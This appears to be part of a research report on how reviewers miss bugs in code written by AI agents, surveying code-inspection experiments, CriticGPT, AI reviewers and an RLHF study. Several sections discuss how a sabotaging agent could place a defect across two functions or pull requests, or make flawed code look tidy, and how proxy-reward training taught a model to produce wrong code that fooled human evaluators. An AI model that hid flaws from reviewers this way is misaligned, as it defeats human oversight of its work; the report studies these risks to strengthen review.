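The program behaves exactly as before, but each function now looks right on its own. A group of ten is within the limit, so `within_limit` gives the correct answer, and adding someone to a group that is within its limit sounds sensible. The mistake is that `add_member` checks whether the group is within the limit before the addition, when it should check whether it will still be within the limit afterwards. A reviewer has to consider both functions together to see this. If `within_limit` was already in the project, the diff shows only `add_member`.

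Some invented numbers show how this can affect a whole change. Suppose a reviewer reads 70% of the code attentively.

- Before the split, every defect sits inside one function and the reviewer recognises half of those they read. The detection rate is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.
- After the split, shorter functions raise recognition to 65% for defects that still sit inside one function. Their detection rate is 0.7 × 0.65 = 46%.
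- Other defects now depend on two functions. If reading one function doesn't make the reviewer more likely to read the other, they read both 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. If they then recognise 30% of these defects, the detection rate is 15%.

If a fifth of the defects end up depending on two functions, the overall detection rate rises from 35% to 39%. Splitting the code raises the detection rate as long as this share stays below about a third. But the defects that come to depend on two functions are much harder to find than before, and a sabotaging agent could make sure its one defect is among them.

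### Defects spread over several classes

Researchers studied this problem in object-oriented code long before coding agents existed. Object-oriented code groups data and the functions that work on it, called methods, into classes. A class can also inherit methods from another class, so a reader may have to open several files to find out what one line does. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood called a defect *delocalised* if recognising it requires information from different parts of the program.

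*Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) describes Dunsmore's first experiment in detail. The analysis covered 41 third-year computer science students, who spent up to two hours inspecting about 200 lines of Java. The code extended a library system that the students had spent weeks designing and programming. Two versions of the code were used, each with ten defects.

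Students could understand 11 of these 20 defects from the 200 lines alone, and on average 76% of students found each one. The other nine required information from elsewhere, and on average 51% found each one. Two of the nine were the same defect, which appeared in both versions, and nobody found it in either.

One delocalised defect was in a method that removes old reservations. The method compared today's date with each reservation itself instead of with the reservation's date. The program still compiled, because Java's date comparison accepts any object. To understand the mistake fully, a reader had to know how the reservation class stores its date and how three classes in Java's own library work. Half of the students found the defect.

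Three of the delocalised defects were easy to find, with detection rates of 74% to 100%. Two of them conflicted with the class diagram and with what students already knew about the system, and students could guess the third from reasonable assumptions about the method. So reviewers can sometimes find a delocalised defect by knowing what the program should do, without tracing the code through every file. This is another reason to give them the original request.

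Short functions seem easy to check individually, but a reader can lose track of how they work together. In this experiment, only three defects were in methods of four lines or fewer, and 83% to 94% of students found each one. Dunsmore also asked 13 software professionals which defects cause the most trouble. Twelve chose defects that require information from several classes, and none chose defects in methods of under five lines. But several complained that many small methods make it hard to follow the order in which a program runs.

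This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separation. The delocalised defects were different mistakes from the local ones, so they may have been harder to find for other reasons. A better experiment would plant the same mistake in both forms, as in the group example. The participants were also students who were new to code inspection. Still, the result fits Baum and colleagues' finding that working memory was related to the number of delocalised defects people found, but not to the number of other defects they found.

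Dunsmore estimates that an inspector of 200 lines of object-oriented code could easily have ten times as much to read after including the code those lines depend on. At 400 lines an hour, reading it all would take five hours instead of half an hour. Few reviewers have that much time, so most have to guess what some of the other code does.

### Splitting one change into two pull requests

Developers often complain about "tangled" changes, which mix unrelated work in one pull request. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested whether untangling them helps. The 28 participants were 12 professional developers and 16 master's or doctoral students. They worked on JPacman, an arcade game with about 3,000 lines of Java, and first programmed three features to get to know the code.

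The participants then reviewed two changes. One gave an enemy in the game new behaviour, and the other was a refactoring, which is meant to reorganise code without changing what the program does. Together, the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted bugs. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each.

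| | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Detection rate | 48% | 40% | |
| False positives | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time (minutes) | 14.2 | 13.4 | 0.66 |

Splitting the change didn't help people find more of the planted bugs, but the result is imprecise because each group had only 14 people. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spread gives a 95% range from 26 percentage points worse to 12 points better for the separate pull requests. A large benefit looks unlikely for changes of this size, but a modest one is possible.

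The only statistically significant difference among these outcomes was in false positives, where a reviewer reports a problem in correct code. For example, one reviewer of the tangled version objected that a loop never used its variable, although the loop needed it to count repetitions. Fewer false positives would save code authors time. But the difference is only five comments, and the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for how many they tested, so it could be due to chance.

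Screen recordings showed that participants with separate pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in. Di Biase and colleagues think this made their remarks more accurate, which suggests how splitting might have reduced false alarms. That they opened these files is also some evidence that smaller pull requests don't make people look only at the part in front of them.

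The groups understood the purpose of the changes about equally well, judging by four questions afterwards, and found the changes about equally easy to understand. However, those with separate pull requests rated the work as better structured and more logically divided. Reviewers can evidently appreciate a well-divided change without finding more of its bugs.

The experiment tested untangling with the same 100 lines of code for everyone, few enough to read in full in one session. Splitting a much larger change could do more to help reviewers cover the code, but it would also create more boundaries where reviewers could miss a defect. di Biase and colleagues mention an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students did better on review tasks with untangled changes in about the same time, so the evidence overall mildly favours untangling.

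### A bug in the first file and a bug in the last

When an agent changes several files, GitHub and most other review tools list them alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's place in the list affects what reviewers find.

Researchers asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The participants didn't know that the first and last files each contained a bug. The researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants by renaming them, so each bug came first for some people and last for others.

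One bug was a wrong boundary. The code gave a 10% discount only to customers at membership levels above 2, but a comment above the function specified levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing `break`, the instruction that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, orders shipped to the UK were also charged the increase for countries not on the list.

| | Found when first | Found when last | p-value |
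|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

The share of people who found the wrong boundary was 25 percentage points lower, or about two fifths lower, when its file came last. The odds of finding it, meaning the ratio of people who found the bug to people who didn't, were 64% lower. Detection of the missing `break` also fell, but by less, and that drop could easily be chance.

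Lower coverage probably explains much of the effect. The first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, though the tool recorded only what was visible, not whether anyone was reading it. It is less clear why the effect was smaller for the missing `break`. Perhaps the omission stands out as a gap in a repeated pattern, while readers have to compare the code with the comment to notice a wrong boundary.

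The boundary bug was also a single wrong comparison in a short function, directly below a comment stating the rule. Even when it came first, 39% of participants missed it. A mistake is easier to see in one short function, but reviewers can still miss it.

Fregnan and colleagues minimized connections between the files, and the two files with bugs were not connected to each other. The result therefore shows the effect of file position without the added difficulty of combining information from different files. In an ordinary change, a reviewer may face both problems if understanding the last file depends on remembering the first.

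The researchers also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, about 27,000 of which had comments from people. Files shown later received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines and whether the file contained tests. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, but this pattern agrees with the experiment.

Reviewers don't seem to notice the effect on themselves. After the experiment, 72.6% of participants said the boundary bug's position had not affected whether they found it. Developers are more worried about file order in general. In a survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 63.9% were concerned that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs, and only 10.2% considered it the best order.

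### What reviewers need to know outside the change

Most of a project lies outside the pull request, however an agent divides its work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, October 2026) measured how often reviewers refer to that other code. A program searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, from 2,034 GitHub repositories, for the names of files, functions and other items that already existed but were not part of the change.

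The program found such a name in 6.5% of the comments. In one case, an agent changed a file in a note-taking project and the reviewer wrote only, "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function was in a file the pull request didn't touch. Some matches could be coincidences, so Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size. Only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments had a match there.

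Comments referred to outside code more often in larger projects. The odds that a comment did so rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. Most of this rise seems to occur between small projects, with fewer than about 300 code files, and mid-sized ones, with up to about 3,000. The data are too imprecise to show whether it continues in larger projects.

Human pull requests in the same repositories showed nearly the same pattern, although Farrag expected a steeper rise for agents because an agent may see only a small part of a large project. The rise was slightly steeper for agents in the main comparison, but the difference disappeared in some other analyses. The "human" group may also include unlabeled code that people wrote with AI, which would make the two groups look more alike. The study therefore doesn't show that reviewers have to point to outside code more often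 when an agent wrote the change.

The study counted what reviewers name, which is probably much less than what they need to know. A check of 600 comments on human and agent pull requests estimated that the program found only 59% of the real references in comments on agents' work. Correcting for these misses and for false matches would put the true share at roughly 9%. But many reviewers look up outside code without mentioning it. Others may not know the relevant code exists, as can happen with the duplicated functions that Huang and colleagues found in agents' pull requests.

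Larger projects also have more functions and files to refer to, so reviewers might mention them more often even without needing more background knowledge. And project members mentioned outside code no more often than other reviewers did, which is surprising if these comments mainly reflect knowledge of the project.

Splitting a change across pull requests can leave relevant code out of the diff a reviewer sees. If an agent puts `within_limit` in one pull request and `add_member` in the next, the first function is already in the project by the time a reviewer sees the second, so the second diff doesn't include it. Two reviewers could each work carefully and still approve a function that looks right, because neither diff would show the mistake.

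### Where to divide the code

The group example becomes much safer if the agent divides the code differently:

```python
# groups.py
def has_room(group):
    # A group can have at most 10 members.
    return len(group) < 10

# signup.py
def add_member(group, person):
    if has_room(group):
        group.append(person)
```

This version has as many functions and files as the faulty one, but `has_room` checks the exact condition that `add_member` depends on. A reviewer can now judge each function alone. If someone wrote `<=` in `has_room`, the mistake would be visible inside that function, because a group of ten has no room. SlopCodeBench's erosion score would not distinguish the two versions. A part is coherent when a reader can say what it should do without knowing the rest of the code.

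Each part should also depend on few details of the others. Dunsmore discusses the Law of Demeter, a well-known rule of this kind that allows a method to call only its immediate neighbours. The method calls a neighbour to do the work instead of going through that neighbour to use another object. Dunsmore points out that this only moves the work to the neighbour, so someone who wants to understand all of it has to read just as much.

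A narrow interface saves reading only if the reviewer can trust the code behind it. Good tests or an earlier careful review might justify that trust. If the same agent has just written both a function and the first code that uses it, the reviewer has less reason to trust either, and should probably see them together. Stacked pull requests can still work if someone also reviews how the parts behave together before the last one is merged.

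Finally, the reviewer needs to read the parts in a helpful order. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examined the orders that reviewers follow on GitHub. According to a summary by Rahman, Codabux and Roy, reviewers departed from alphabetical order 44.6% of the time, often starting with the largest changes, the tests, or files related to the description. In Rahman, Codabux and Roy's own survey, 66% of reviewers wanted tools to group files by dependency or let them choose the order.

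Dunsmore's second experiment tested reading code in a logical order, with 53 students inspecting extensions to a hotel booking system. In one session they read however they liked. In a later session they started with the code that depended least on other code and wrote a short summary of each method as they went. When another method used one they had summarized, they could consult the summary instead of rereading the code.

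Students found slightly more defects with this approach, but the difference was not statistically significant. On one extension the average rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 13, and on the other from 3.0 to 3.4 out of 10. The clearest gain was on three delocalised defects that nobody found when reading freely, but that 12% to 32% of students found with the ordered approach. Everyone used the ordered approach second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the order from that of the summaries.

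The ordered approach did worse on one defect, a call that passed its inputs to another method in the wrong order. Of the students who read freely, 75% found it, compared with 32% of those who followed the reading order. The students who followed the reading order had already read the method being called and could have checked their summary of it, but Dunsmore thinks the approach may have discouraged them from looking back. A tool or agent that suggests a reading order should therefore also make it easy to return to earlier code, for example by showing a function's definition next to each new call.

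## How often reviewers miss planted bugs and convincing errors

Most detection rates come from experiments in which researchers plant the defects themselves, because real projects don't come with a list of their defects. Dunsmore, for example, needed such a list to compare two ways of reading code.

### Why researchers plant bugs

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tried to measure detection on real code. A pool of 11 experienced developers at Lucent Technologies inspected the code of a new compiler over 18 months. The researchers wanted to know what share of the defects each inspection found, but nobody knew the total. They considered three ways to get around this:

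- Compare the number of defects found per thousand lines, as SmartBear later did at Cisco. This figure is available at once but inaccurate.
- Estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 defects, another finds 8, and 4 of these are the same (the numbers are invented). The second reviewer has found 40% of the first one's defects. If they found 40% of all the defects too, the total is 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20.
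- Wait, and count the defects that turn up in testing and use. This is the most accurate method, but it takes a long time and still leaves out defects that nobody ever notices.

The overlap method failed at Lucent because it relies on defects that more than one reviewer found, and reviewers often had none in common. When reviewers rarely find the same defects, each has probably found only a small part of the total, though they may also be good at spotting different kinds.

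Porter and colleagues compared defects found per thousand lines of code. Their comparison is safer than the one at Cisco because they assigned the number of reviewers at random, so each team size should have received a similar mix of easy and difficult code. Across 88 inspections, neither the number of reviewers nor the number of teams made a significant difference to how many defects people found. However, the researchers stopped using lone reviewers partway through because those inspections seemed ineffective.

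Of the issues that the teams recorded, only 18% were true defects, while 60% concerned readability or coding standards and 22% led to no change.

When researchers plant bugs, they know how many there are to find, but the detection rate they measure applies only to those bugs. Invented bugs may be subtler, more serious or more closely packed than the ones programmers make by accident. Real bugs from a project's history have a different bias, because researchers can use only the ones somebody eventually noticed, which may leave out the hardest to find.

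In experiments by Baum and colleagues, di Biase and colleagues, and Tufano and colleagues, reviewers often missed half or more of the planted bugs, even though they knew researchers were watching.

### Vulnerabilities that people miss until someone mentions security

Security flaws can be harder to notice than ordinary bugs, because the program often works as intended until someone attacks it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The code had one of two vulnerabilities:

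- For 80 people, the program pasted text from the user straight into a database command, so an attacker could enter text that changed the command. This is SQL injection, a textbook flaw that many programmers know by name.
- For the other 66, the program accepted a quantity without checking its range, and a negative number would benefit the user in a way nobody intended.

Both flaws occur because the program uses its input without checking it. After the review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

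| Vulnerability | Found in the first review | Found only after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 people) | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity (66 people) | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

People found the flaw that looked familiar three times as often as the unchecked quantity. Differences in effort don't seem to explain this, because about half of each group found an ordinary bug planted in both versions. Some people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability.

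The warning helped, but part of the gain may have come from reading the code twice, since no group took a second look without a warning. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in a later experiment, *Less is More*, by using separate groups. They gave 150 people 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote the user's email address and password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

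| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security review (41 people) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Security review with a 22-item checklist (35 people) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Security review with a 7-item checklist made for this code (41 people) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the detection rate rose from 12% with ordinary instructions to 54% when reviewers were simply asked to focus on security, or about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues describe detection as eight times as likely, but that figure compares odds. The checklists did not significantly improve detection further, although the shorter one listed only items relevant to the code and covered both flaws.

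Everyone in this experiment read the same 160 lines, so the difference came from what they were looking for. It was larger than the differences Baum and colleagues found between small and large changes, and those Fregnan and colleagues found between the first and last file. A reviewer can read a flawed line carefully and still miss the flaw because they are checking for something else. One participant who missed the logged password said they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security".

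Still, about half of the people who knew to look for security problems missed the logged password. Many of those who missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge to spot it, which instructions can't supply during a review.

### Bugs that contractors planted in ChatGPT's code

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. If the raters miss bugs, this process rewards buggy code. For this reason, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on problems in an answer (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

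To find out whether it worked, they needed model-written code with known bugs. They had contractors produce it in three steps, which they called tampering:

1. The contractor took an answer that ChatGPT had written and edited the code to add subtle bugs.
2. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. They checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

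Other contractors reviewed the code for comparison. They came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per task. At SmartBear's rate of 400 lines an hour, they could have reviewed more than 300 lines in that time, and the snippets were typically short, so a lack of reading time is unlikely to explain many of the misses.

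Raters then compared the critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They had the description of the planted bug, so they could tell whether each critique caught it.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques and attributed the gap mainly to people making fewer comments. They ranked missing knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, second and the difficulty of the bugs third.

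When collecting bugs for the study, contractors kept ones that an AI critic sometimes missed, which should have made the models look worse. CriticGPT had trained on tampered code and the human reviewers had not, which may have helped it, but ordinary ChatGPT also beat the reviewers without that training.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for natural bugs. These rates measure preference rather than detection. The planted bugs were, on average, more severe and harder for people to spot. The natural bugs came from answers in which a rater had already noticed a clear problem, so they were all bugs a person could find.

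The researchers also had contractors edit CriticGPT's comments. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the model's critiques. Contractors often deleted comments and rarely added any, so they helped more by removing poor comments than by finding bugs the model had missed.

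Tufano and colleagues found that developers who started from a ChatGPT review reported more low-severity issues than those working alone, but no more high-severity ones.

CriticGPT also found errors that raters had missed in OpenAI's training data. The researchers ran it on answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code, and asked people to recheck those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater rechecked supposedly flawless answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers.

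### What AI reviewers catch now

CriticGPT reviewed one short piece of code at a time, but today's AI reviewers can search a whole project. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested these newer reviewers on 1,000 pull requests with naturally occurring bugs from 98 open-source projects. In half of the pull requests, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge, and in the other half, the bug was merged and fixed later.

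The agents were not told that each change contained a bug. They listed their findings in order of severity and got credit if one of the top five matched the known bug. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 64.2% of those that people had missed, or 71.9% overall. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, found 47.7%. Newer models have come out since, so current rates may be higher.

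Yang and colleagues put the figure for human reviewers at 50%, but this only reflects how they built the benchmark, with half its bugs caught by people and half missed. It isn't a measured detection rate. They also report that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. That is the 50% that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half:

50% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

The sum assumes that people would still catch everything they caught without the agent. That is reasonable if they finish their own review before reading the agent's, but the experiment by Tufano and colleagues suggests it is less safe if they read the agent's review first.

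The agents had some of the same weaknesses as people. They missed more bugs in larger changes and in changes that mixed code with tests and configuration. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required knowledge from outside the diff. On 800 further tasks from one company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Some agents also relied on misleading descriptions or comments.

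The agents rarely ran code to check their reasoning. Claude Opus 5 did so in 9.7% of its steps and spent most of the others reading and searching. As with the security reviews, changing the instructions improved detection. A prompt that encouraged agents to explore more raised it by up to 5.8% and increased cost by about 10%.

An older model raised far fewer of the same issues as human reviewers. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4 raised only 10% of the quality issues that human reviewers had raised in 240 pull requests. About 40% of its additional comments still pointed to meaningful problems that the reviewers had not reported. The study covered every kind of suggested improvement, so its 10% isn't directly comparable with the 79.6% for bugs.

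### Training a model to pass a quick check

OpenAI wanted CriticGPT to keep raters' mistakes out of training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured the possible effects of training on such mistakes.

The researchers used contest-style programming problems with an average of about 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. They started with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate correct solutions.

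The researchers next trained the model with RLHF, but they had too few human judgments of programs to learn from. In a pilot, people mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers approximated this by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts more closely than it matched true correctness. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63). The correlation between the evaluators' verdicts and true correctness was lower, at 0.49.

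Ten evaluators then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. All were experienced in Python, and most were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more when they were right.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that people approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
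| All judgments that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program (seconds) | 540 | 558 |

Evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. If every rejection of a wrong program counts as a detection, the detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%. This count is generous, because evaluators can reject a wrong program for a mistaken reason.

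People tried at least as hard with programs from the trained model. They spent 18 seconds longer on each one, and their tests were slightly more numerous and more varied.

Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, and the average increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The false approval rates cover only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 of the 250, judging by how the researchers drew their sample. A rough calculation that treats these judgments as independent gives a 95% range of 5 to 32 percentage points for the increase in false approvals. False approvals probably rose, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

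Wen and colleagues also trained a version on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed every test. People judged its programs for 160 of the problems. The model solved more problems than before, false approvals rose much less than with the stand-in reward, and the evaluators' confidence matched their accuracy better. This suggests that the larger rise in false approvals came from the gap between what the stand-in reward checked and what was correct, and that reinforcement learning alone doesn't make wrong code convincing.

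### How the wrong programs looked

After the model was trained on the stand-in reward, its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one example, the original model put its main logic in a small function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model answered the same problem with nested loops and conditions and no helper functions. The evaluators had trouble following this code, so they relied on tests. The program passed every test they wrote, and they wrongly judged it correct. It passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the original model's program passed 58.3%.

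This is the most direct evidence so far of a link between code style and missed errors. A model wrote the programs, the researchers knew which ones were wrong, and both the structure of the code and the false approval rate changed. A plausible explanation is that people who can't follow the logic have to judge a program by its results, and a wrong program can still give the right results in a few simple cases.

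The misleading programs in the experiment were also tangled, which favours dividing code into functions and counts against the idea that neat, modular code makes reviewers less careful. But the programs were short solutions to contest problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about long, heavily commented pull requests, where reviewers may run out of time before they reach the difficult part.

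The training changed at least three things at once, though:

- The wrong programs were better at passing simple tests, which is what the reward encouraged.
- They contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.
- They were harder to read.

Only the last of these is about style. A well-organised program that passed all the evaluators' tests might have fooled just as many people.

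Researchers could isolate the effect of style by writing the same wrong program in two ways that behave identically and showing each version to different people. Both versions would give the same test results, so any difference in approvals would have to come from how the code looks. Singh and colleagues came closer to this by deliberately varying complexity, and their participants accepted more incorrect revisions in complex code.

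### An attempt to repeat the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found problems that may explain the change in style. The reward depended only on tests, so it gave the model no direct reason to write tangled code. But the training setup cut off programs after 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). A program that is cut off fails its tests, so the model may have learned to write dense code to fit the limit. About a third of the problem descriptions were also too long, so the model saw them with the end missing.

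Chandna and colleagues mostly examined the other half of the original study, in which a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers. False approvals had risen there too, from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. They found that the training had shortened the stories so much that the model couldn't have worked out the answers to more than 85% of the questions. The model that scored its arguments was given none of the story, so the answering model could do little except learn to sound right.

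They repeated the training for one of the two rewards with a newer model, full stories and a few other corrections. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original setup. The original researchers defended the limited information as realistic because human raters often can't check everything either. That may be true, but companies have good reason to show the whole question to the models they train.

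Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations and made only small checks for programming. They still think training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt this experiment shows how much ordinary training leads models to do so. The programming result therefore hasn't failed a replication, but it is based on ten evaluators and one small model with an unusual limit on length.

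### Tidy code as evidence of honesty

The model in this experiment needed no intention to deceive, because training had favoured programs that passed a quick check. Sabotage is deliberate, and a defence against one of these problems may not work against the other. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was very good at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model in this experiment.

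Reviewers have some reason to trust a human colleague's tidy code, because people who take care over names and structure probably take care over logic too. How much a reviewer can infer from tidiness depends on how often flawed code is also tidy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one change in ten is flawed and that 80% of sound changes are tidy.

- If only 40% of flawed changes are tidy, then tidy changes are safer than average. The flawed share among them is 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 5%.
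- If the author can make flawed code look as good as sound code, 80% of flawed changes are tidy too. The flawed share among tidy changes is then 10%, exactly what it was before anyone looked.

In the second case, a reviewer who checks tidy code less carefully does worse than one who ignores its appearance. An AI system that controls its own style could create this situation deliberately, and an honest one may come close to it by accident if it formats all its code well, whether or not the logic is right.

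The tampering study by McAleese and colleagues offers a little evidence that flaws don't always show on the surface. They trained models to tell tampered code from untouched code. Small models struggled, and larger ones did better. The contractors had edited code that ChatGPT wrote, so most of its style presumably stayed the same. Telling the two apart therefore probably took some understanding of what the code did.

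A team can respond by limiting the author's choice of style. If a project has one accepted way to query the database or check an input, anything unusual stands out. The experiments on vulnerabilities fit this idea, since most people recognised SQL injection, which has a familiar pattern, but few noticed a missing check. A rule that every function must check its inputs in the same place would make a missing check visible.

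Conventions help reviewers less when a function checks its input where the project requires but applies the wrong rule, as in the group that accepts an eleventh member. Departures from conventions can also have innocent causes, such as an unusual task or an old file, so they are a useful warning only in projects where code written in good faith rarely breaks them.

People still disagree about how much conventions would help against an AI system that deliberately hides a flaw. The experiments with planted bugs, with RLHF and with a sabotaging agent do not vary style and deliberate sabotage together. Conventions also take effort to enforce, as the inspections at Lucent showed, but automatic tools can check many of the rules, which would leave reviewers more time for the logic.

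## Getting models to write code that people can check

Conventions limit what an agent can do in one project. A team can try to change how the agent writes in general, and the easiest way is to ask it. Researchers have also adjusted a model's internal activity as it works, and trained models to produce work that others can check.

### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tested instructions on SlopCodeBench, where agents keep extending their own programs. In the main comparison, the "just-solve" prompt told agents only to meet the specification. The researchers then gave three OpenAI models two other prompts:

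- *Anti-slop* listed habits to avoid, such as unusual error handling, variables used only once, heavy nesting and comments that a person wouldn't add.
- *Plan-first* told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy it. It included the same list of habits.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
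| GPT-5.3 Codex | Just-solve | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Just-solve | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Just-solve | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

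Both prompts made the code cleaner, and the anti-slop prompt helped more. The paper is inconsistent about the largest drop in erosion, giving "up to a third" in the abstract and 62.3% and 57.6% elsewhere. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.49 to 0.21, a drop of 57%.

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the average human repository (0.34), and GPT-5.5's code was only slightly more verbose than that average (0.21, compared with 0.19). Much of the gap between agents' code and human code therefore seems to depend on what people ask for.

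However, the prompts did little to slow the decline. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with cleaner code than it started with. The agents received the instructions again at every checkpoint, so the decline wasn't due to forgetting them. From the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt also included an instruction to focus only on the new features. This may have discouraged agents from tidying old code, but code also declined under the plan-first prompt, which included an instruction to tidy and had no such restriction.

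The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. The share of checkpoints where the program passed every test fell by 2.4 percentage points with anti-slop and 3.6 with plan-first. GPT-5.5 had the largest drop, from 29 of the 196 checkpoints passed to 18 with anti-slop. These losses are uncertain because each checkpoint repeats the earlier tests, so one early mistake can fail several checkpoints in a row. If the losses are real, reviewers would have to catch a larger share of the defects in the cleaner code to let the same number through, and nobody has tested whether they do.

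The anti-slop prompt also leaves the hardest style questions to the agent. It calls for appropriate documentation but no extra comments, and it forbids giant functions while also discouraging "a ton of helper methods".

Ye and colleagues tested which parts of a prompt make single functions more readable. They gave Claude 4.6 sixteen versions of the prompt for each of 328 short problems. One version contained only the task, and another added seven parts to it. The other fourteen either added one part to the task or removed one from the full prompt. They then used their readability model to score the 5,024 solutions that passed the tests.

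Adding a description of the desired style to the bare task significantly improved the scores, as did adding a list of things to avoid. Removing either from the full prompt made no significant difference, perhaps because the two overlap. Only removing the function signature, which gives the function's name and inputs, made a significant difference. Telling the model to act as an expert or take another role had no significant effect in either test.

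All the parts together explained less than 30% of the variation in scores, so wording a prompt well has a limited effect. Ye and colleagues point out that developers can also ask for a more readable second version, but they usually have to read the first one to know what to ask for. That reading takes up some of the time cleaner code was meant to save.

### Steering a model's internal activity

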